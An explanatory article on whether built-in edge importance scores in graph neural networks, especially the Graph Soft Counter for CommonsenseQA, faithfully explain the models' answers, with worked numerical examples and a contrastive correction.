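# Importance scores built into graph reasoning models, and whether they explain the models' answers

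## Graphs, importance scores and what it means to explain an answer

A graph is a set of points (nodes) and the links between them (edges), and a graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of drugs, banks use them to detect fraud, and researchers in language processing use them to answer questions with the help of a store of facts. The computation inside a GNN is hard to follow, so some designs give every edge or node an importance score, a number that people read as how much it mattered to the output. In principle, these scores let a person trace an answer back to particular facts. Whether people are right to read the scores this way depends on how the model computes them and on what one wants explained.

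### Graphs and message passing

A knowledge graph stores facts as concepts (nodes) connected by labelled relations (edges). ConceptNet, a free graph of everyday knowledge, matters most here. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) represents the fact that a dog has a tail as the triple (dog, HasA, tail). This version has 36 core relations, including AtLocation, UsedFor and Desires, with over 21 million edges and over 8 million nodes in many languages. A node is normally a word or phrase, not a meaning. The metal "lead" and the verb "lead" therefore share one node, so an edge that looks relevant to a question may belong to the wrong sense of the word.

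A GNN works on a graph by message passing. For example, a graph might have three nodes, dog, bone and tail, with one edge between dog and bone and another between dog and tail. Dog starts with the number 1, bone with 2 and tail with 4. In each round, every node adds its neighbours' current numbers to its own. After the first round, dog has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, bone has 2 + 1 = 3 and tail has 4 + 1 = 5. After the second, bone has 3 + 7 = 10, which includes the 4 that started at tail, two edges away.

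Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, give the general form:

h_v(k) = COMBINE( h_v(k−1), AGGREGATE{ h_u(k−1) : u a neighbour of v } )

Here h_v(k) is the representation of node v after k rounds, or layers. It is a single number in the toy example, where both functions are addition, but in a real network it is usually a long vector, and training sets the details of the functions. In a network with k layers, each node receives information from up to k edges away. To give an answer for the whole graph, a last step (the readout) pools the representations of all the nodes, for instance by averaging them.

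Many networks also weight the messages. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each message by an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the two nodes and their relation. If the message from bone to dog had weight 0.9 and the one from tail 0.1, dog would stand at 1 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 3.2 after one round. These weights are natural candidates for importance scores, but they are harder to interpret than they look because the same edge takes part in every layer, as Dai and colleagues point out. In the unweighted example, bone's final 10 contains its own starting 2 twice, once because bone kept it and once because it travelled to dog and back.

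### Answering a question with text and a subgraph

CommonsenseQA is one of the standard tests for systems that combine a language model with a knowledge graph. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, built the test's 12,247 five-choice questions from ConceptNet. They showed a crowd worker one concept and three others linked to it by the same relation. For river, the three were waterfall, bridge and valley, all linked by AtLocation. The worker then wrote questions that each fit only one of the three. One asks where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day (a waterfall). Finally, the worker added two wrong answers, one from ConceptNet with the same relation to river and one the worker made up.

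A typical system handles the answer choices one at a time. It joins the question to one choice, say waterfall, and feeds the text to a language model, which turns it into a vector. It also looks up the ConceptNet nodes that the question and the choice mention, and retrieves a subgraph around them. Yasunaga and colleagues use a ConceptNet of about 800,000 nodes and 2.5 million edges. They collect the nodes on paths of up to two edges between the mentioned concepts, and keep the 200 that a language model rates most relevant. The GNN passes messages over this subgraph and summarizes it. A small network then turns the text vector and the graph summary into one number.

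The system repeats these steps for bridge, valley and the other choices, so each answer has its own subgraph and score. It then picks the answer with the highest score. *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering* (Zhai and Zubiaga, 2023) describes this rule for the whole class of models. Training raises the score of the correct choice relative to the others.

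### Built-in explanations and explanations made afterwards

People usually turn importance scores into an explanation by showing only the highest-scoring edges. Some model builders have treated the scores themselves as proof that a model is transparent. In *KagNet*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) called their question-answering network "transparent and interpretable" because of its intermediate attention scores. In *GNN Is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made a similar claim for the Graph Soft Counter, a module that computes one number per edge and adds the numbers up.

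These are built-in explanations because the model produces them while computing its answer. A self-explainable GNN goes further, with one part that scores edges or nodes and a second part that classifies from the high-scoring portion of the graph. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. For example, GNNExplainer searches for a mask that hides as many edges and node features as possible without changing the trained network's prediction, and presents what remains as the explanation.

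The line between built-in and post-hoc explanations is less clear than the surveys suggest. *Graph Learning* (2025) defines post-hoc methods as working without access to the model's internal parameters, and *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) names limited access to the model's decision-making as their weakness. But Dai and colleagues also count gradient-based methods as post-hoc, and computing a gradient (how far the output moves for a tiny change in the input) means going through the model's internals. Attention weights are also hard to classify. The model computes them on the way to the answer, which makes them built-in, but Zhai and Zubiaga call the explanations that people later extract from them post-hoc.

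*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for building explanations into models. A separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

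Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs may give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that relies on race could reproduce the predictions quite well even though the model never used race. Rudin writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes".

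This argument is persuasive for the models Rudin has in mind, which have tight limits on their form. One of them predicts re-arrest with three rules about age and past crimes, which a person can hold in mind all at once. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 inputs. The argument's guarantee does not carry over to a GNN that outputs one number per edge, because the GNN's answer also depends on many other numbers that it does not show.

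Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, replied to Rudin on this point. They argue that a claim that a model is inherently interpretable must pass the same tests as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, which many researchers considered inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on it. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested several self-explainable GNNs in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* and found that the models' own explanations were in many cases no more faithful than random subgraphs of the same size.

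### Inspectable, plausible, faithful

Suppose a system is asked whether a dog would enjoy a bone or an umbrella. It picks the bone and reports a score of 0.9 for the edge (dog, Desires, bone) and 0.1 for (dog, HasA, tail). The scores are inspectable, since anyone can read them off the computation. They are also plausible, meaning that they match what people expect. Testing whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model relied on for its output, requires intervening on the model, for example by deleting the Desires edge and running the system again. If the system now picks the umbrella, it was relying on that edge, as the 0.9 suggested. If it still picks the bone by the same margin, because the language model could answer from the text alone, the score was plausible but unfaithful.

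If the tail edge had the 0.9 instead, and deleting that edge made the system choose the umbrella, the score would be faithful, but nobody would accept "dogs have tails" as the reason for giving a dog a bone. The score would still be valuable to a developer, because it would show that the model relies on an irrelevant fact. A faithful explanation can also be found for a model that outputs no scores, by deleting edges one at a time to see which ones matter.

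Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst of these cases. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction about a defendant with a convincing explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because tidy-looking highlights go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore keep human opinion out of any test of faithfulness. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will fail on some inputs.

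How to measure it is still an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

For graphs, most of these tests change part of the input and check whether the output changes. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes a faithful explanation as one that contains all and only the elements responsible for the prediction, and tests it for sufficiency and necessity. An explanation is sufficient if the answer stays the same when everything outside the explanation changes or disappears. It is necessary if the answer changes when the explanation itself changes or disappears. The complete subgraph is always sufficient, since nothing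 lies outside it, but it does badly on necessity, because much of it can change without affecting the answer. The necessity test can also miss elements that support the answer. If two separate paths both support "bone", the answer stays the same when either one is deleted, so neither looks necessary.

A model can be designed so that its built-in explanation is sufficient for its answer. *A Self-Explainable Heterogeneous GNN for Relational Deep Learning* (2024) presents a network that computes only on the subgraph it gives as its explanation, so nothing outside it can affect the result. Whether the subgraph was also necessary still had to be tested by experiment.

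### What the score is supposed to explain

An importance score can be faithful to one thing and misleading about another. Suppose a system answers the earlier river question by adding a text score and a graph score for each answer, as the Graph Soft Counter does. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Answer | Text score | Graph score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterfall | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
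| bridge | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| valley | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Suppose the edge scores in the waterfall subgraph add up to exactly 1.5 and so fully account for the graph module's output for that answer. They still account for less than half of the system's total score of 3.5 for waterfall. They also don't explain why the system chose waterfall over bridge, because the graph module scored bridge higher and waterfall won on its text score.

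In real systems, too, explaining the graph module does not fully explain the whole system. Aglionby and Teufel argue in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering* (2022) that any explanation drawn from the graph part of such a system must be incomplete, because the language model also reasons about the question and helps pick the answer. In their experiments, accuracy barely changed when they replaced a question's subgraph with one from another question.

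The benchmark results fit this. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the language model RoBERTa answered 68.7% of CommonsenseQA test questions correctly without a graph, and 73.4% with QA-GNN's graph module attached. Zhai and Zubiaga add that the language model can make up for a poorly trained graph module, so a correct answer is not evidence that the graph contributed. Most of these systems also feed both vectors into a final network instead of adding two scores. That network's output does not divide into a text share and a graph share, so there is no way to say what fraction of the total the edge scores cover.

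The choice between answers depends only on the differences between their scores. Waterfall leads bridge by 3.5 − 2.3 = 1.2 points, of which the text contributes 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the graph 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3. An edge that adds the same amount to every answer has no effect on the choice, however high its importance score. This is likely in CommonsenseQA because Talmor and colleagues built it so that the same relation links river to waterfall, bridge and valley. The edge a reader would point to in the winning subgraph may therefore have an equivalent in each of the losing ones.

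Rudin shows the same problem with images. Attention maps for one photograph of a dog looked almost identical whether they were meant to support "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute", and Rudin objects to the habit of showing explanations only for the correct label. Dai and colleagues list contrastivity as a quality of a good explanation, meaning that the explanation of one prediction should be distinguishable from the explanations of others. For a question-answering system, that means showing the edge scores for the rejected answers next to those for the chosen answer.

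## The Graph Soft Counter, a module that adds up one number per edge

Wang and colleagues presented the Graph Soft Counter at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. The module computes a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, which they call a soft count. They arrived at the design by examining three larger networks to see which parts were unnecessary.

### Pruning three larger networks

The three networks were KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN. KagNet encodes the separate paths in the subgraph between question concepts and answer concepts. MHGRN (Feng et al., 2020) can pass a message along several edges within one layer. QA-GNN, the largest, has five layers of attention-weighted message passing.

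The tool for taking them apart was sparse variational dropout, a method for shrinking neural networks that Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017) introduced in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*. Dropout means disturbing a network at random during training, so that it does not come to depend too heavily on any one part. In the version used here, training replaces each weight θ with a noisy copy:

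w = θ(1 + √α · ε)

Here ε is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and α sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.01, w is usually within 10% or 20% of θ. With α = 100, the noise is typically ten times as large as the weight, and w carries almost no information.

Molchanov and colleagues learn a separate α for every weight during training. The training objective rewards both accurate predictions and large values of α, so α stays small for weights where noise would spoil the predictions and grows for the rest. Training then pushes θ towards zero for the weights with large α, because the noise is proportional to θ and would otherwise affect the output. Those weights can then be deleted. This method cut the number of parameters in some small image-recognition networks by a factor of up to 280, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

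Wang and colleagues applied the method to all the linear layers in the three graph modules and recorded the share of each layer's weights that remained. In all three networks, the layers that process the initial node embeddings lost nearly all their weights. A node embedding is a vector that represents one concept, which lets a network treat "bone" differently from "umbrella".

The most detailed pruning results are for QA-GNN. It computes its attention weights by comparing a "query" vector from one node with a "key" vector from another, and pruning cut the layers that produce these vectors to a small fraction of their size. The layer that handles the language model's relevance scores for the concepts could be removed completely. The edge encoder, a small network that turns an edge's relation and the types of its two nodes into a vector, was much harder to prune. Only the system's last layer,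 which outputs the answer's score, kept a larger share of its weights than the edge encoder did.

The Graph Soft Counter did not lower accuracy. The figures below are for the test questions in Lin and colleagues' split of CommonsenseQA, which researchers use because the answers to the official test are not public.

| Network | Accuracy as published | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| KagNet | 69.01% | 70.48% |
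| MHGRN | 71.11% | 72.66% |
| QA-GNN | 73.41% | 73.57% |

The apparent gains are not strong evidence that pruning helps. The unpruned figures match those in the earlier paper by Yasunaga and colleagues, so the two columns come from different rounds of training. QA-GNN's gain of 0.16 points is also much smaller than the 0.92-point spread between its own runs.

The pruned network's accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the original QA-GNN experiments. Yasunaga and colleagues found that relevance scoring raised accuracy on the development questions from 75.56% to 76.54%, but the pruned network reached 77.64% on the same questions without the layer that processes those scores. A possible explanation is that pruning also protects against overfitting, which could more than make up for the lost information.

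Pruning happened during training, so the networks could adapt to losing their node embeddings. The results therefore show that a network can reach the same accuracy without information about which concepts its nodes represent, but not that the original QA-GNN, which trained without any pressure to drop weights, made no use of that information.

### The edge encoder as a lookup table

The Graph Soft Counter keeps the edge encoder and removes nearly everything else. It uses the same kind of graph as QA-GNN, which has one node, the context node, that does not come from ConceptNet. This node represents the question and answer choice together, and it has an edge to every concept that either mentions.

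Every node in this graph has one of four types: context node, question concept, answer concept or other concept. Every edge has one of 38 relation types. Seventeen of these are ordinary relations such as "desires" or "is part of", and two link the context node to the question concepts and answer concepts. The other 19 are the inverses of these, such as "desires (inverse)", because the graph stores each edge in both directions.

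To score an edge, the encoder takes in the type of the node at one end, the relation, and the type of the node at the other end, as a list of zeros with a 1 in three places, one for each input. A layer of 32 units processes the list, and a second layer turns the result into a single number x. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then converts x into the edge's soft count, a number between 0 and 1. An x of 0 becomes 0.5, an x of 3 becomes about 0.95, and an x of −3 becomes about 0.05. Since the soft count is always positive, an extra edge can raise an answer's graph score but never lower it.

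The encoder's input does not include the concepts themselves. If a question mentions both dog and bone, the edge (dog, Desires, bone) gets the same soft count as (cat, Desires, sleep) in a question that mentions both cat and sleep. There are only 4 × 38 × 4 = 608 possible inputs, so a developer could compute the soft count for each one and replace the trained encoder with a lookup table.

Most of those entries are never used. The counter performs best when its graph contains only the concepts mentioned in the question and the answer choice. There are then 34 ordinary relation types (17 in each direction) and four ways to pair a question or answer concept with another, which makes 136 kinds of edge. Edges to and from the context node add four more, so everything this version of the module learns about graphs fits into 140 numbers.

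Wang and colleagues report that the module has about 3,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 2.8 million for QA-GNN's graph module. The true figure may be lower, because the layer sizes they give (47, 32 and 1) work out to 1,569 weights and biases. The input should have 4 + 38 + 4 = 46 places, but Zhang (2021), a coauthor, gives both 46 and 47 in the dissertation *Knowledge Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks*. The larger networks also need a stored embedding for each concept in ConceptNet, which the counter does not use.

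### Two layers of addition

After the encoder come two layers with no trainable parameters. Each layer does two things:

1. Every edge adds the current value of the node it starts from to its own value.
2. Every node replaces its value with the sum of the values on the edges that lead into it.

All nodes start at zero. After the second layer, the value of the context node is the graph score. (The published pseudocode has a small slip in step 2, where it sums a variable that it never defines. The version in Zhang's dissertation corrects this.)

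This procedure looks like ordinary message passing, but working through the two layers by hand gives a much simpler result, which Wang and colleagues do not spell out. Write s(e) for the soft count of edge e. In the first layer, step 1 changes nothing because all the nodes are at zero. Step 2 then gives each node v the total of the soft counts coming into it:

n₁(v) = sum of s(e) over all edges e into v

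In the second layer, an edge e from node u to the context node has the value s(e) + n₁(u). The context node adds these up:

graph score = sum of [ s(e) + n₁(u) ] over all edges e from a node u to the context node

Now suppose that every concept in the graph has exactly one edge to the context node. The s(e) terms cover all the edges that lead into the context node. The n₁(u) terms cover all the edges that lead into any other node. Each edge in the graph leads into exactly one node, so the formula counts every edge once:

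graph score = sum of s(e) over all edges in the graph

The condition holds when the graph contains only question and answer concepts, because the context node has an edge to each of them. If a concept appeared in both the question and the answer and got two edges to the context node, its incoming edges would be counted twice.

The sum leaves out some edges when the graph contains concepts that neither the question nor the answer mentions. Suppose "animal" is such a concept in a graph about dogs and bones. An edge from "animal" to "dog" is counted, because "dog" passes its total to the context node. The sum omits an edge from "dog" to "animal", because "animal" has no edge to the context node and two layers are too few for its value to get there by another route.

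The number of layers also affects what the graph score counts. With one layer, the score would cover only the edges into the context node, so it would mostly reflect how many concepts the system had found. With three, it would count many edges more than once.

In the last step, the system adds a text score to the graph score. A single linear layer computes the text score from the language model's vector for the question and answer choice. The language model in these experiments is RoBERTa-large.

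### A worked example

Wang and colleagues list the 30 largest soft counts from a trained encoder. Here is a selection:

| From | Relation | To | Soft count |
|---|---|---|---|
| question concept | desires (inverse) | question concept | 0.9632 |
| question concept | desires | question concept | 0.8902 |
| question concept | is | question concept | 0.8470 |
| question concept | does not desire | question concept | 0.6995 |
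| answer concept | is | question concept | 0.3073 |
| answer concept | desires | question concept | 0.2207 |
| question concept | desires (inverse) | answer concept | 0.1310 |
| question concept | is at location of | question concept | 0.1006 |
| question concept | desires | answer concept | 0.0445 |
| question concept | is the antonym of | question concept | 0.0399 |

The last row has the smallest soft count of the 30, so every kind of edge missing from the full list has a soft count of 0.0399 or less. These include all the edges to and from the context node.

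These numbers are enough to follow a question through the module by hand. In an invented example, the question is "What kind of dog would enjoy a bone?" and the answer choices include poodle and wolf. The system finds two concepts in the question, dog and bone, and the graph contains the fact that dogs desire bones. The poodle graph also has the fact that a poodle is a dog, while the wolf graph has the fact that wolves desire bones. For now, every unlisted edge counts as zero.

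| Edge | Poodle graph | Wolf graph |
|---|---|---|
| dog to bone, "desires" | 0.8902 | 0.8902 |
| bone to dog, "desires (inverse)" | 0.9632 | 0.9632 |
| poodle to dog, "is" | 0.3073 | |
| dog to poodle, "is (inverse)" | 0 (unlisted) | |
| wolf to bone, "desires" | | 0.2207 |
| bone to wolf, "desires (inverse)" | | 0.1310 |
| **Graph score** | **2.1607** | **2.2051** |

The graph module gives wolf the higher score, by 0.0444. Running the two layers step by step gives the same totals. In the wolf graph, bone has 0.8902 + 0.2207 = 1.1109 after the first layer, dog has 0.9632 and wolf has 0.1310. The second layer adds all three values into the context node, which gives 1.1109 + 0.9632 + 0.1310 = 2.2051.

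Treating the unlisted edges as zero does not affect the outcome. Both graphs have two question concepts and one answer concept, so they have the same kinds of edges to and from the context node, and these edges add the same amount to both scores. The only other unlisted edge runs from dog to poodle. Even if its soft count were as high as 0.0399, poodle would reach 2.2006, still below wolf's 2.2051.

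The system will still answer "poodle" if poodle's text score is more than 0.0444 higher than wolf's. The two "desires" edges between dog and bone make up most of both graph scores, but they add 1.8534 to each, so they cancel out. This problem is discussed in the next section.

The soft counts that come straight out of the encoder are the numbers that should be read as importance scores. Wang and colleagues suggest printing the values of all edges and nodes after each layer and tracing the score back through them, but the edge values change from layer to layer. In the example's wolf graph, the edge from dog to the context node has a soft count close to zero, but its value in the second layer is about 0.96 because it carries everything that flowed into dog.

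Adding the two directions together also makes sense, since both come from a single fact. The fact that wolves desire bones adds 0.2207 + 0.1310 = 0.3517. A fact that ran the other way, from a question concept to the answer, would add far less. For example, if the question mentions a dog and the answer is "bone", the forward edge of (dog, Desires, bone) has a soft count of 0.0445. The reverse edge is not on the list, so the whole fact adds at most 0.0844.

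### How accurate it was in 2021

Wang and colleagues tested the counter on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a set of 5,957 four-choice questions about elementary science. In the table, the number after ± is the spread between training runs.

| System | CommonsenseQA (in-house test) | OpenBookQA (test) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large alone | 68.69% ± 0.56 | 64.80% ± 2.37 |
| RoBERTa-large with QA-GNN | 73.41% ± 0.92 | 67.80% ± 2.75 |
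| RoBERTa-large with the Graph Soft Counter | 74.48% ± 0.41 | 70.33% ± 0.81 |

These results are now of historical interest, because language models have improved so much since then. The comparison between the graph modules still matters, because they all used the same language model. The Graph Soft Counter did at least as well as QA-GNN with about a thousandth of the trainable parameters, and it trained in about two hours on one graphics card, while the other modules often took more than ten.

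Whether the counter did better than QA-GNN is less certain. Its lead of 1.07 points on CommonsenseQA is not much larger than the spread between QA-GNN's runs, and on the official CommonsenseQA test the two scored almost the same, at 76.2% and 76.1%. Its lead on OpenBookQA depends on how one picks the version of QA-GNN to test. According to Wang and colleagues, the QA-GNN paper originally reported 70.53%, slightly above the counter's score, but it picked the best version from each run by its score on the test questions. When they picked by score on the development questions, which is the proper method, they got 67.80%.

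The counter's clearest win came on OpenBookQA when the language model also received relevant science facts as text. It scored 86.67%, against 82.77% for QA-GNN and 78.40% for the language model without a graph. Zhang reports that it scored 87.4% on the test's public leaderboard, just ahead of the 87.2% of UnifiedQA, a language model about 30 times as large. Wang and colleagues report in their conference slides that the counter also beat other GNNs on MetaQA, a set of film questions.

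A larger graph did not improve accuracy on CommonsenseQA. When Wang and colleagues let the system retrieve additional concepts from ConceptNet, up to 32, 64, 128 or 256 nodes, accuracy was between 72.78% and 74.40%. Using only the concepts in the question and answer gave the best result, 74.48%. This is also the setting where the graph score is exactly the sum of all the soft counts.

### Counting edges without soft counts

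Because adding up soft counts works so well, Wang and colleagues also tested plain counting, with a baseline they call a hard counter. It counts how many times each combination of node types and relation occurs in the graph, for example three edges of the kind "answer concept, is, question concept". A small two-layer network then turns the counts into a graph score, without any message passing.

On the CommonsenseQA in-house test, the hard counter scored 73.62% with one-hop counts and 74.13% with two-hop counts. Both scores are above QA-GNN's 73.41%, and the two-hop score is within half a point of the Graph Soft Counter's.

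The two counters are closer relatives than they appear. Every edge of the same kind has the same soft count, so when the graph contains only question and answer concepts, one can group the edges by kind and write the Graph Soft Counter's score as

graph score = sum over all kinds t of (number of edges of kind t) × (soft count of kind t)

The soft counter's score is a weighted sum of the counts that the hard counter starts from. The hard counter's network can also combine these counts in other ways. For instance, it could give a second "is" edge less credit than the first, or let one kind of edge count against an answer. The soft counter can't do either, but the hard counter's extra flexibility did not improve accuracy.

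Wang and colleagues conclude that existing GNN modules for question answering "may only carry out some simple reasoning such as counting". As further support, they compare which questions each system answers correctly. The counter's correct answers overlap most with those of another run of the counter, followed by those of QA-GNN, MHGRN and RoBERTa alone, in that order. They take this to mean that the counter has learned more or less what the other modules learned. But the systems' accuracy follows the same order, and a more accurate system will tend to share more correct answers with any other system. The comparison is also noisy, since even two runs of the counter were both right on only 69% of the questions.

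The accuracy results are strong evidence that these two benchmarks require only counting from the graph. They are weaker evidence about what QA-GNN computes, since two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Yasunaga and colleagues found that QA-GNN scored 58.8% on questions with words such as "not" or "unlikely", compared with 54.2% for the language model alone. Cutting the edges between the context node and the concepts lowered the score to 55.1%, which removed most of the gain. They concluded that passing messages between the question and the graph helps QA-GNN handle negation.

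The counter's graph module cannot do this. If adding "not" to a question leaves its concepts unchanged, the graph score stays the same, and only the text score can change. Comparing the two systems on these questions would help show whether QA-GNN does something that counting cannot, but Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

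## What the soft counts explain and what they leave out

Wang and colleagues call the Graph Soft Counter "highly interpretable". They argue that a user can trace the graph score back through the printed values to see "why the model scores the answers like that". Their evidence is a diagram of one such trace and the list of 30 soft counts. They did not test whether the scores are faithful or run a study with users. Still, the formula for the graph score and the published list are enough to check much of the claim on paper.

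### What happens when an edge goes missing

The claim holds for the graph score itself. When the graph contains only the concepts in the question and the answer, the graph score is the sum of all the soft counts, so deleting an edge between two concepts lowers it by exactly that edge's soft count. In the wolf graph from the worked example, deleting the edge from wolf to bone lowers the score from 2.2051 to 1.9844. Also deleting the reverse edge lowers it to 1.8534.

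The order of the deletions makes no difference, because the encoder scores each edge independently. In QA-GNN, by contrast, deleting an edge raises the attention weights of the other edges in its group, because a function called softmax makes the weights in each group add up to a fixed total.

Wang and colleagues do not mention one exception, the edges into the context node. A concept's total reaches that node through a single edge. Deleting the edge from bone to the context node in the wolf graph lowers the score by that edge's soft count, which is at most 0.0399, and also by the 1.1109 that had collected at bone. The edges into the context node have some of the lowest soft counts, but deleting them causes some of the largest drops in the score. If all of them are deleted, the graph score is zero.

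The same cut is much less drastic in QA-GNN, where a pooling step also uses the other nodes. When Yasunaga and colleagues removed all the edges between the context node and the concepts, accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development questions fell from 76.5% to 74.8%.

### The highest scores belong to edges that every answer shares

The nine highest soft counts on the list all belong to edges between two question concepts, and so do 20 of the 30. But the question is the same for every answer choice, so the same edges between question concepts appear in every answer's subgraph. They add the same amount to each score and cancel when the system compares the answers. (An answer that repeats a word from the question may be an exception, because the repeated concept could change its type.)

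In the worked example, the two "desires" edges between dog and bone contribute 1.8534, which is 86% of poodle's graph score and 84% of wolf's. If "umbrella" were also a choice and ConceptNet had no fact linking umbrellas to dogs or bones, it would still score 1.8534, assuming again that every unlisted edge counts as zero. A user who read the three traces from the largest number down would see the fact about dogs and bones first in each.

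Wang and colleagues write that a higher soft count means an edge "is more important, and can contribute more to the final graph score". They are right about the contribution to the score, but wrong about the importance of these edges if "important" means that the edge affects which answer the system picks.

The way such systems learn raises a further doubt about the top of the list. Training changes each soft count according to how a small increase would affect the correct answer's lead over the others. With cross-entropy, the usual training objective for multiple-choice questions, the gradient for edges of kind t is

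sum over answers k of (p_k − y_k) × n_k(t)

Here p_k is the probability the system assigns to answer k, y_k is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest, and n_k(t) is the number of edges of kind t in that answer's graph. If every answer has the same number n of these edges, the sum is n × (1 − 1) = 0, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so do the y values. The corresponding sum is also 0 for any objective that depends only on the differences between the answers' scores.

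Training therefore does not directly push a soft count between two question concepts up or down. These soft counts change during training only because the encoder uses the same 32 hidden units for every kind of edge, so an adjustment to "answer concept, is, question concept" also shifts "question concept, is, question concept". The nine largest importance scores on the list are probably by-products of what the encoder learned about other edges. This would also explain why "desires" and "does not desire" have similar values between question concepts, 0.8902 and 0.6995, although they mean opposite things.

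### A contrastive score

The same problem arises in additive models, an older family of statistical models. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) defines an additive model as a constant plus one function for each input feature. The counter's graph score fits this definition because its features are the numbers of edges of each kind, and each function multiplies one of those numbers by a soft count.

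Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, showed that additive models become misleading when there are more than two possible outputs, because adding the same function of a feature to every class's score doesn't change any prediction. They drew six models with three classes and a single feature, all of which made identical predictions. In one model, the curves for all three classes rose with the feature. In another they all fell, and in a third they oscillated.

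Their remedy is to search among the equivalent versions of a model for one whose curves rise and fall with the average predicted probability of each class, while moving as little as possible. Without the first requirement, the solution is to subtract the average change across the classes. The equivalent correction for the counter is to compare an answer's edges with the average over all the answers:

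contrastive score of kind t for answer a = s(t) × [ n_a(t) − average of n(t) over all answers ]

where s(t) is the soft count. For the three invented answers, adding up both directions of each fact gives the following scores. The totals are rounded separately.

| Fact | Poodle | Wolf | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs desire bones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a poodle is a dog | +0.205 | −0.102 | −0.102 |
| wolves desire bones | −0.117 | +0.234 | −0.117 |
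| **Total** | **+0.088** | **+0.132** | **−0.220** |

Wolf still leads poodle by 0.044 after the correction. The fact that took up most of the original traces now has a score of zero, and readers can see that umbrella has no links to the question.

A simpler version subtracts a single rival's scores. Wolf gains 0.3517 over poodle because wolves desire bones and loses 0.3073 because a poodle is a dog. This is the right calculation for a user who wants to know why the system preferred wolf to poodle, but it gives little information about the other choices.

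Zhang and colleagues found that even experts can misread a comparison with a single reference class. They trained a model on US births in 2011 to predict whether an infant lived or which of 11 categories of death applied. Plotted relative to survival, all 11 risks appeared to fall as birthweight rose to 3 kilograms. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked why the risks did not differ more by cause. After the correction, the model's risk of death by accident was lower for the smallest babies.

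### "Dog desires bone" without the dog or the bone

People find "dog desires bone" convincing in a trace because they know about dogs. The encoder never receives the concepts, so a sensible-looking trace is not evidence that the module used any knowledge about dogs.

The concepts do matter earlier, when the system looks them up in ConceptNet, because they determine which edges it finds, and the presence of an edge is informative. An accurate reading of the trace would be "ConceptNet links two of the question's concepts by a 'desires' relation", which is a much weaker statement than "the model chose this answer because dogs like bones". The weaker statement holds even when the link is irrelevant to the question. For example, an edge about lead, the metal, would add its full soft count in a question about leading a team.

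Ignoring concepts does not seem to reduce accuracy much, even in larger networks. In *Great Truths are Always Simple*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) removed QA-GNN's language model and compressed the node embeddings in its graph module. Performance held up even with only one number per concept, whereas deleting many of the edges at random lowered it significantly. They concluded that the relations are what the module needs. One number can still distinguish some concepts, so the experiment does not prove that QA-GNN ignores them completely. But it does suggest that users of QA-GNN should be just as careful about assuming that a highlighted edge shows the network used the fact it represents.

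### No edge can count against an answer

Because soft counts are always positive, even a relation that a person would treat as counterevidence raises an answer's graph score. If ConceptNet contained the fact that wolves do not desire bones, that fact would raise wolf's score slightly, by up to 0.0798 counting both directions together.

Answers with many edges to the question therefore have an advantage, whatever those edges mean. An answer that mentions several concepts, or one very common concept, is likely to have more edges than an answer with one rare word. Eight edges with a soft count of 0.0399 each, the highest value an unlisted kind of edge can have, would add 0.3192, which is more than the 0.3073 for the edge from poodle to dog. Comparing edge counts for the chosen and correct answers on questions the system gets wrong would show whether this happens often enough to matter.

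The restriction to positive numbers probably reduces accuracy very little, since the hard counter, which can penalize edges, did no better. It does limit the explanations, because a trace can list only points in an answer's favour. The contrastive score contains negative numbers, but these mean only that other answers have more edges of that kind, not that the module counted anything against the answer.

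### How often does the graph change the choice?

The trace covers the graph score but not the language model's text score. Wang and colleagues do not report typical text scores, so readers cannot tell from their paper whether a graph lead as small as wolf's 0.0444 would normally matter.

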